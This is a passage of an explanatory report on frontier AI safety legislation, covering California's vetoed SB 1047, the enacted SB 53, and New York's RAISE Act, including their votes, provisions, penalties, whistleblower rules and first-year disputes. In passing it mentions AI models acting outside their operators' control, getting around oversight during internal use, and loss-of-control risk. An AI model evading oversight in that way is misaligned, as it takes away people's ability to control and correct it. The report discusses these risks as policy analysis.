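Chamber of Progress told senators that the bill made developers engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The Senate committee's staff answered that leading researchers and the companies' own executives had described the threats as real. They also cited the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which had argued that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm.

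Much of the bill was a way of gathering evidence. That is a better defense of it than a list of worried experts, which is weak evidence about what any particular model can do. The bill required developers to test their models, record the results and let auditors examine their compliance. A company that could spend $100 million on computing could afford this, and it could release any model that did not pose an unreasonable risk. The weak point was the phrase "unreasonable risk", because in 2024 there was no accepted test for whether a model posed one. A developer therefore could not be sure in advance that a court would agree with its judgment.

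In a letter dated August 15, 2024, eight California Democrats in the U.S. House asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They were Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Scott Peters. They argued that federal scientists had not finished developing the necessary standards and tests, and that the bill would discourage companies from sharing models openly. They also thought it put hypothetical disasters ahead of existing harms such as deepfakes and discrimination.

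The last complaint is weaker because SB 1047 did not crowd out other AI bills. Pillsbury (2024), a law firm, counted 38 AI bills that the legislature sent to Newsom that session, including measures on deepfake nudes and election tampering. The letter is also dated the day the Appropriations Committee amended SB 1047, so its signers were judging the older, stricter text.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that a shutdown requirement and liability for what others did with a model would make releasing open-weight models too risky. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, were among the prominent researchers who opposed the bill, and both defended open development.

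The Assembly committee dealt with the shutdown problem by limiting the duty to copies the developer controlled. Liability was harder to resolve because the committee's staff doubted that the original developer could guarantee the safety of every modified copy. The staff relied on leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4's training data amounted to 13 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). OpenAI's guidance implied that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning, or one part in 65 million, could begin to change a model's behavior. If so little training can change a model, someone who downloads it might remove its safeguards very cheaply.

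The final bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety. Even so, it would probably have prevented some open releases. If a stranger could turn a model into an aid for mass murder at trivial cost, publishing its weights would be hard to defend as reasonable. Supporters could answer that preventing such releases was the purpose of the bill, and that it would have affected few models at first. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest prominent open-weight model of mid-2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, according to Meta, which is well under the bill's threshold.

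The August amendments were meant to reassure people who modify open models, but they appear to contain a drafting error. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have become the developer of a new covered model. The June version had left the original developer responsible for copies with less fine-tuning than that. Read literally, the final definition included such copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so it left out the cheaply fine-tuned copies that had worried the Assembly committee most.

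### Regulating models or their uses

The Chamber of Commerce coalition also argued that lawmakers should regulate high-risk uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It warned that a small model built for a malicious purpose could be more dangerous than a large one built responsibly. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, likewise preferred narrower measures, such as those against deepfake pornography.

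Regulating uses can address biased lending or hiring, but it works badly for the harms SB 1047 targeted. Someone planning a biological attack would ignore a requirement to file an impact assessment, and a model acting outside its operator's control has no approved use to regulate. Only the developer can test for these dangers before release. The coalition was right that size is a crude measure, but that is a reason to add some smaller models to the bill, not to exempt the large ones.

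Chamber of Progress argued instead that the rules would entrench the largest companies. Wiener replied that the vast majority of start-ups would have no new duties. His reply is convincing for companies that build on other people's models, but less so for a well-funded newcomer trying to train its own frontier model.

### A matter for Congress

CalChamber (2024) argued that the federal government was already addressing the issue, and its coalition warned that state laws would be inconsistent. This position was reasonable in spring 2024, because President Biden's executive order was still in force and the federal standards institute was working on testing guidelines. OpenAI also preferred federal rules.

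Wiener answered that it was doubtful Congress and the White House would act together, and later events supported him. The executive order was revoked in January 2025, and two years after the veto Congress had not passed a law on frontier models. The bill also allowed for federal action, because it would not have applied where federal law preempted it.

### The votes

The Senate first passed the bill on May 21, 2024, by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the amendments the next day by 30 to 9. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gave the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, but FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists 48 votes in favor. The lower figure was probably an early count, because Assembly members can add their votes after the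 roll call.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had enough support in the Senate but was six votes short in the Assembly. The legislature did not attempt an override.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, one day before his deadline. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) begins by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But Newsom did not accept all of the industry's arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and thought a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. He vetoed the bill over two other complaints, about which models it covered and about evidence.

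Newsom first objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that this could give the public a "false sense of security", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or used sensitive data, in a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill* (2024). He complained that it applied strict standards even to the basic functions of a large system.

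These criticisms imply opposite problems with the bill's scope. It covered too little if small models are dangerous, and too much if the basic functions of large models are harmless. Wiener made much the same point in his response, which appears in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

The worry about small models has some merit. Biden's order had used a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, and SB 1047 had no equivalent. The point about deployment is weaker. The bill's duties applied to the model as a whole, so a shop using a covered model to answer customers would have had no duties. A system's setting is also a poor guide to weapons risk, because a general chatbot could help a bioterrorist without being used in a hospital or a bank. Newsom himself did not treat the complaint as decisive a year later, when he signed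 SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and also applies regardless of where a model is deployed.

His second complaint was that California should not settle for a law that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not define the phrase, which presumably means measuring how quickly dangerous abilities are growing and basing the rules on the results. This is different from requiring an incident before regulating, which he had expressly declined to do.

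The demand had merit because nobody had shown that models become able to help make a weapon at around 10^26 operations, a figure that came from a placeholder in Biden's order. Wiener had told the Senate committee that a model's average performance rises predictably with training computation, but he acknowledged that performance on any single task is harder to predict. Helping to make a weapon is a single task, or a short series of them.

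Developers held much of the evidence Newsom wanted. SB 1047 would have made them run the tests, keep detailed results and give the attorney general an assessment of the harms each model might cause. By vetoing it, Newsom gave up one way to get the analysis he had asked for. His own argument about small models was also a prediction, and his veto message offered no measurements to support it, so it did not meet the standard he applied to the bill.

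In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action called the veto a setback for responsible AI development and said that supporters would keep working on legislation. Newsom asked a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, one of the bill's best-known critics, to help design "workable guardrails". He convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to draw up a policy framework for regulating these models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

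## California's SB 53, signed in 2025

### The expert group and the evidence dilemma

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group circulated a draft in March 2025 and released its final report on June 17. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) offered legislators eight principles without supporting or opposing any bill.

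The veto had left open how much evidence a state needs before it regulates. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, written by nearly 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act on limited evidence may impose useless or unnecessary safeguards, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities could cause harm before any safeguards exist. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this passage at the start of their July 2025 analysis of SB 53.

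Bommasani and colleagues responded in their report by broadening what counts as evidence. Medical regulators can often rely on randomized trials, but the science of testing AI models is too immature for anything similar. They therefore also accept simulations, adversarial testing (in which testers try to make a model misbehave) and the history of other technologies. On this view, a legislature can act on a well-supported prediction before anyone observes the harm.

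The report also recommends evidence-generating policy, meaning rules that produce information for later decisions. Suppose a law requires developers to publish the results of tests that measure how much their models could help someone make biological weapons. After a few generations of models, legislators could see whether the danger was growing fast enough to justify stricter rules. Such a law lets the state act early without committing to safeguards that may turn out to be wrong.

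The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their models, so the state lets them design their own precautions but requires them to publish what they do. Outsiders check the companies' claims through independent testing, incident reports and tips from protected whistleblowers.

Newsom had asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis", and the report partly provided one. A press release from Wiener quoted its finding that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the March draft. The report cited Google's warning that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, and OpenAI's statement in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. These warnings are evidence of a trend, but they came from the companies and relied on the companies'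 own thresholds. They also don't show that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. The report suggested that a computing threshold might work best as an easy first filter for finding companies that deserve a closer look.

### What the report drew from other industries

The report uses the tobacco industry as a warning about secrecy. Cigarette companies hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, so the public and lawmakers had to decide without the best available evidence. AI developers likewise know more about the risks of their models than anyone else.

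The comparison with tobacco is loose, because Google and OpenAI had published the warnings that the report cites. It works better as an argument for compulsory disclosure, since a company that publishes its test results voluntarily can stop when they become embarrassing.

The report supports outside review with the example of energy companies, whose internal simulations predicted serious and possibly irreversible harm. It argues that independent assessment could have helped policymakers limit the damage. It adds that disclosure can only reveal what a developer knows. Even an honest company may miss a danger that outside testers with different expertise would find.

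The early internet supports the report's case for acting soon, because design choices made at the beginning became hard to reverse. But tobacco and energy are famous examples because the warnings were correct, so we can't use historical cases like these to estimate how often early warnings turn out to be right.

### From a whistleblower bill to a transparency law

The version of SB 53 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee heard on April 8, 2025, would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047. The bill became a law on safety frameworks only later. The committee had received no timely opposition. The Senate passed the bill on May 28 by 37 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

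Wiener expanded the bill on July 8, three weeks after the expert report came out. He added requirements to publish safety protocols and transparency reports and to report serious incidents. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that the original whistleblower protections remained.

On July 16 the Assembly privacy committee strengthened the bill further. Wiener agreed to require annual independent audits from 2030, which would give the small AI auditing industry four years to grow, and to lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The committee's staff argued that developers should not assess themselves without outside checks.

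Most of the later changes favored the industry. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists them in its September 11 analysis and says they were meant to address opponents' concerns. The changes removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risk from internal use. The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer.

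The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on September 12 (PolicyRisk, *California SB 53*), and the Senate approved the amended text 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on September 29. He later said it "does a little, not enough" (quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025).

### Which companies and risks the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets two levels of duties. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report for each new model, report critical safety incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework and send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations, so the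 law can apply before the model is finished.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that people can find in much the same form without a foundation model. Harm involving other software counts only if the model materially contributed to it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The final wording also narrowed the law considerably by covering only harm from a single incident, where the July version covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". If a model carried out 100 separate frauds of $20 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the $1 billion threshold. A court might treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, but the July version would have clearly covered it.

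The July version also covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. Under the final law, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. If a criminal personally directed a model through an attack on a power grid, the attack might therefore fall outside the definition, even if it killed hundreds of people. The law is stricter about weapons, where expert-level help to a human is enough. Bommasani and colleagues had advised lawmakers to focus on the risk that a model adds to older technologies such as search engines. By that test, expert help with hacking is hard to distinguish from expert help with a weapon.

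### Safety frameworks and transparency reports

A large developer's framework must explain how the company approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, and the review before the company releases a model or uses it extensively itself. They also include the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights from theft, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight.

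The law sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects. A developer could choose a very high threshold for dangerous biological capability and comply by describing it. It must explain its approach to using outside assessors but does not have to hire any. Companies have some reason to avoid an empty framework, because rivals, journalists and customers can compare what each company publishes.

The framework has legal force mainly because the company must comply with it. If a company promises to run a particular test before release and skips it, the attorney general can seek a penalty. This may encourage companies to write vaguer promises, since specific ones are easier to break. A company can lawfully weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The law requires the company to review its framework at least once a year.

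Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report mostly describes the product. It gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps they took under the framework.

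Developers can put all of this in a system card, a document that many of them already publish with a new model. For these companies, the main change is that they can no longer skip the card or mislead readers in it. The July version of the bill would also have required developers to explain why they were releasing a model and to disclose any limits they had placed on outside assessors. Those details would have helped readers judge whether an assessment was serious.

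The law bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Developers may redact trade secrets and information whose release could harm public safety, cybersecurity or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

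### Internal use, incident reports and penalties

SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of the risk from using their models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. The law doesn't say how often or how thoroughly they must carry out these assessments. Their frameworks must cover internal use, but each company decides what to promise. The summaries are confidential, so outside researchers can't compare them or point out weak tests, and the office needs enough expertise to do that itself.

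A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The law counts most kinds of events as critical safety incidents only if someone has already been hurt, which limits how much the state will learn from this system.

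Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in $1 million in less than a day. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing, so its maximum penalty for a first violation would have exceeded $10 million.

SB 53's penalties are easier to trigger than those in SB 1047, which required a violation to cause harm or an imminent threat to public safety before its percentage penalties applied. Under SB 53, the attorney general can act against a company that publishes its framework late or ignores part of it, even if nobody is harmed. A company that commits several violations could also face several penalties. For the largest developers, bad publicity and the cost of litigation would probably hurt more than the fine.

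### How SB 53 compares with SB 1047

SB 53 and SB 1047 use the same computing threshold and both address catastrophic risks, but SB 1047 would have let the state challenge a developer's decision to release a dangerous model, whereas SB 53 mostly requires the developer to explain that decision.

| Duty | SB 1047, final text of 2024 | SB 53, enacted in 2025 | What the change means for a developer |
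|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | A cheap training run no longer escapes the law, but a company with low revenue avoids most duties |
| Before training | Security measures, a written protocol and the ability to shut the model down | No separate duties | It can start training without first meeting a state standard |
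| Safety document | A protocol, with reasonable care to prevent critical harm | A published framework that the company must follow | It chooses its own standards but can be penalized for breaking them |
| Release | Banned if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A transparency report | It makes the final decision, subject to its framework |
| Internal use | The same ban, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance | Confidential summaries of risk assessments | It informs the state but does not need to meet a state standard |
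| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None | It avoids the expense and the outside scrutiny |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | It usually has more time to investigate before reporting |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of computing costs, then 30 percent, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation | It risks less money but can face a penalty before any harm |
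| Whistleblowers | Protection even when a model was too small for the bill to cover | Protection for employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Fewer of its workers have the special protection |
| Cloud computing | Providers had to identify customers able to train a covered model | No rule | It can rent computing power without this check |

SB 53 follows the expert report's advice on disclosure more closely than its advice on verification. Bommasani and colleagues considered third-party assessment essential, but the legislature removed the only provision that required it. Industry commenters had told the group that AI auditing lacked settled standards and enough qualified firms. Those were good reasons to delay the audits, but the July version of the bill had already delayed them until 2030.

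### Whistleblower protection

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee for reporting a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the report is true and makes it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the whistleblower monthly updates on the investigation.

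The expert group had recommended much broader protection, covering all employees, contractors and third parties, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The Assembly committee recorded that contractors were removed, so Future of Privacy Forum appears to be mistaken in listing them among the people protected by the final law. An outside tester who finds a serious problem may therefore know as much as an employee but lack the same protection.

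The narrow definition matters less for reports of lawbreaking. An older California law protects any employee who tells the authorities about a suspected legal violation. Before SB 53, a company that released a model without following its own safety policy might not have broken any law. A large developer that does so now violates SB 53, so the older law probably protects an engineer outside the safety team who reports it. SB 53's own protection is most useful for reports of a serious danger that involves no legal violation.

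SB 53 lets successful plaintiffs recover their lawyers' fees, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law does not provide compensatory or punitive damages. It predicts long and expensive litigation over what relief is available. In *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative asked for protection for employees who go public after other channels fail, which the final law does not offer.

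### Did OpenAI's exit agreements lead to these protections?

On May 17, 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been making departing employees sign lifelong promises not to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back theirs and released most of them from the promises. In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI risks.

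The sponsors' arguments suggest that these events may have influenced SB 53, which Wiener introduced the following January. In a letter quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2025, the sponsors warned that AI companies used broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements that could discourage employees from taking safety concerns to the government. OpenAI's exit agreements were the best-known example.

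The committee's analysis does not mention those agreements or any other case. It names OpenAI only as one of several companies that already had an internal process for raising concerns. In July, the Assembly privacy committee linked the whistleblower protections to the expert report and left the details to the Assembly Judiciary Committee. SB 1047 had also contained whistleblower protections, so Wiener had an earlier text to draw on.

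In April, the bill would have barred developers from using a "rule, regulation, or policy" to silence employees. By July, "contract" had been added to the list, and the final law kept it. The added word addresses agreements like OpenAI's more directly, which is another clue that the drafters had OpenAI in mind, although a careful drafter might have added it anyway.

The final law would have fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI's agreements stopped people from criticizing the company in public, but SB 53 protects only reports made to the government or inside the company. The act would protect a safety researcher who warned the attorney general about a dangerous model, but not one who told a newspaper. It is also unclear how well a law written for employees protects people who have already left.

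The exit agreements were probably part of the reason for the whistleblower protections, but the committee records don't prove it. The agreements are a modest exception to the claim that no incident prompted SB 53. A company had been caught discouraging criticism, and lawmakers later restricted a similar practice across the industry. No model had hurt anyone, though, and the agreements do little to explain the rules on frameworks and catastrophic risk that Wiener added in July 2025.

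### Where the companies and trade groups stood

Anthropic proposed its own transparency rules for frontier developers on July 7, 2025, the day before Wiener expanded SB 53. The Assembly committee cited that proposal when it added a $100 million revenue threshold. Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, after offering only qualified support for SB 1047 a year earlier.

OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In an August 12 letter that did not name SB 53, it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. Legislators did not grant the full request, but the final law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept reporting under certain federal rules in place of its own. After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI welcomed this provision as a path toward working with the federal government.

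Meta's position on SB 53 was less clear. In late August it announced a political fund to support California candidates friendly to the AI industry. In September it described the bill as a step toward balanced regulation but thought it could still be improved.

Trade groups resisted the bill more than the developers did. As of September 11, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless amended. The Assembly committee cautioned that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the September 5 changes. Two of the bill's sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, testified for it at the hearing, according to a CalMatters transcript.

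The whistleblower bill had no recorded opposition in April, so the later transparency rules seem to have provoked most of the resistance. The largest developers already published similar documents, so they had less to fear from those rules than many of the trade groups' other members might have expected. A common legal minimum could even help a company that already spent money on safety tests, since its competitors would have to disclose their own tests.

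### The first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, but it was not obvious which companies it covered. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found that OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers as of January 26, and classified only OpenAI as large. xAI may also qualify as large, because it merged with the social network X in 2025 and the law counts affiliates' revenue toward a developer's size.

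Other companies may have crossed the computing threshold without announcing it. Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, although it had not disclosed how much computing it used. A company that wanted to avoid the law could also keep its computing use secret.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under the law in February 2026, claiming that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the safeguards were required only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows that rules companies write for themselves are hard to enforce, because a court may have to decide what the company meant before the attorney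 general can prove a violation.

The public has little information about what developers have told the state, because incident reports, internal risk summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. Beginning January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized annual report on incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Until the office sends its first report, outsiders may not know whether developers reported any incidents in 2026.

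Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned before the law took effect that the state would have no systematic way to verify compliance. It said the attorney general would have to rely on news reports, whistleblower tips and his own suspicions. The Midas Project's complaint fits that prediction, because it came from outsiders comparing a company's public documents.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) assess SB 53 more favorably in *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026. They call the law a "critical first step" and credit it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. They say its approach allows government bodies to verify what companies claim. However, the state has limited means of doing so because the statute provides for no audits or state testing, and officials mostly depend on documents that developers prepare.

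The report's contributors know the subject well but are not all outsiders. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also one of the California report's two lead writers. Since working on the new report, Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, and his move should help the office evaluate what it receives.

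Ziosi and colleagues identify three main gaps in California's system. The state needs more capacity to evaluate models, and it needs to make sure that developers report enough information about serious incidents. It also needs to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research, which might improve so quickly that a quarterly summary could be out of date before an official read it.

The report also lists some basic questions of implementation that remain open: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should decide which incident reports need urgent attention. Its summary of the law's first year mentions no penalties, although the attorney general could be investigating a company without saying so.

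## New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Like SB 1047, the bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, but only after legislators agreed to replace most of it with California's wording.

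### How the bill began

Assembly member Alex Bores, a Democrat with a background in computer science, wrote the first draft of the RAISE Act in August 2024 and sent it to all the major developers for comment. He wrote another draft in December and asked for a second round of edits, according to Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025). California's legislature was still considering SB 1047 in August 2024, so Newsom's later veto of that bill cannot have prompted Bores's first draft.

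Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, learned from the fight over California's SB 1047. In *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, an MIT Technology Review article reprinted by Government Technology, he said that some of the criticism of SB 1047 had been in good faith. His draft left out that bill's shutdown requirement, public computing cluster and new oversight board.

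Bores introduced the bill on March 5, 2025, and Senator Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, introduced it in the Senate three weeks later. In his sponsor memo, quoted in MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025), Bores said developers should have a safety plan, get an outside review of it, not fire employees who raise concerns, and disclose major security incidents. He wanted to "reduce the chance that AI, intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all". According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Poised to Enact First-of-Its-Kind AI Safety Law*, lawmakers also cited warnings from developers, safety researchers and national security experts about how quickly AI was advancing.

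The Senate passed the bill almost unanimously on June 12, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. In a press release that day, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report on hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. He also cited the same OpenAI warning about biological threats that California's expert group had used.

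The RAISE Act was an anticipatory law. Before introducing the bill, Bores said he was not talking about "any model that exists right now". Gounardes mentioned some harms that had already happened, including surveillance in China and scams run from Cambodia, but the bill did not regulate surveillance or ordinary fraud. In November 2025 Bores pointed to a cyberattack that Anthropic had just disclosed, in which a group the company believed was backed by the Chinese state had used AI with little human involvement. He thought the law should require such disclosures. Anthropic's disclosure came five months after the legislature passed the bill, so it can't explain the vote.

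### Supporters and opponents

The New York State AFL-CIO (2025), the state's main labor federation, compared the bill to building codes in an op-ed. The federation wrote that leading companies had already released models that could help develop biohazards. OpenAI made the weaker claim that its model could help experts with planning.

The advocacy group Tech Oversight Project (2025) and ParentsTogether organized a letter to Hochul from more than 150 parents. The bill had no provisions specifically about children, so the parents' support probably reflected a wider distrust of technology companies.

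A coalition opposing the bill called it premature in a letter published by the R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The coalition argued that the sponsors had not shown that the benefits would exceed the costs. It also asked why the bill exempted Empire AI, a computing project run with the state's universities, if models were inherently dangerous. The objection to the exemption has some force, because a model's danger does not depend on who trains it.

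Anthropic's Jack Clark thought some of the definitions were too broad or unclear. The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* linked his criticism to a worry about smaller developers. That worry is hard to reconcile with the text, which applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected instead that a focus on catastrophes ignored present harms such as worker surveillance and the strain data centers put on power grids.

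### The bill before and after the amendments

The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is the bill as Bores introduced it. The legislature passed a shorter version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and Hochul signed it unchanged in December. The changes she had negotiated came later in a chapter amendment, New York's term for a separate bill that legislators promise to pass in return for the governor's signature. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the text of the amendment.

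| Subject | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed in June and signed in December 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Same | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
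| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Test records | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Same | No rule |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including contractors | None | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, for a narrower set of incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 5 percent of computing costs, then 15 percent | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

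The RAISE Act does not require third-party audits, although some accounts say it does. For example, eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* said the bill required them. The March 2025 version did, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. Like SB 53, the amended law requires large developers to describe their use of outside assessors but not to hire any. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) correctly reports that the final law has neither an audit requirement nor whistleblower protection.

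### The ban on releasing dangerous models

The June bill prohibited large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As in SB 1047, the ban also applied to most uses of such a model inside the company. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop violations of the ban.

Legislators had weakened the ban before Hochul saw it. Under the March version, a developer was responsible for harm caused by another person if the developer's activities made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The June version required that the developer's activities be a substantial factor in the harm, that the other person's conduct be foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and that reasonable precautions could have prevented or mitigated the harm.

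A company that released a model that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon could have argued that an attack was possible but not probable, since very few users are terrorists. The ban would therefore have been easier to apply to a model that caused harm by acting on its own than to one that helped a criminal.

The amended law does not ban the release of models that pose a catastrophic risk. A company could conclude that its model posed such a risk, publish a summary of that conclusion and release the model anyway, as long as its own framework allowed this. New York could penalize the company for breaking its framework or misleading the public, but not for the release itself.

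### The negotiation with Hochul

Hochul had until roughly the end of 2025 to act, and venture capital firms and technology groups lobbied against the bill in the meantime, as Tech Brew (2025) reported. She first offered to replace it with a nearly exact copy of California's SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors found this too weak, and the two sides were deadlocked for a time. Legislators eventually accepted California's text as the base and won several additions. Hochul signed the bill eight days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws.

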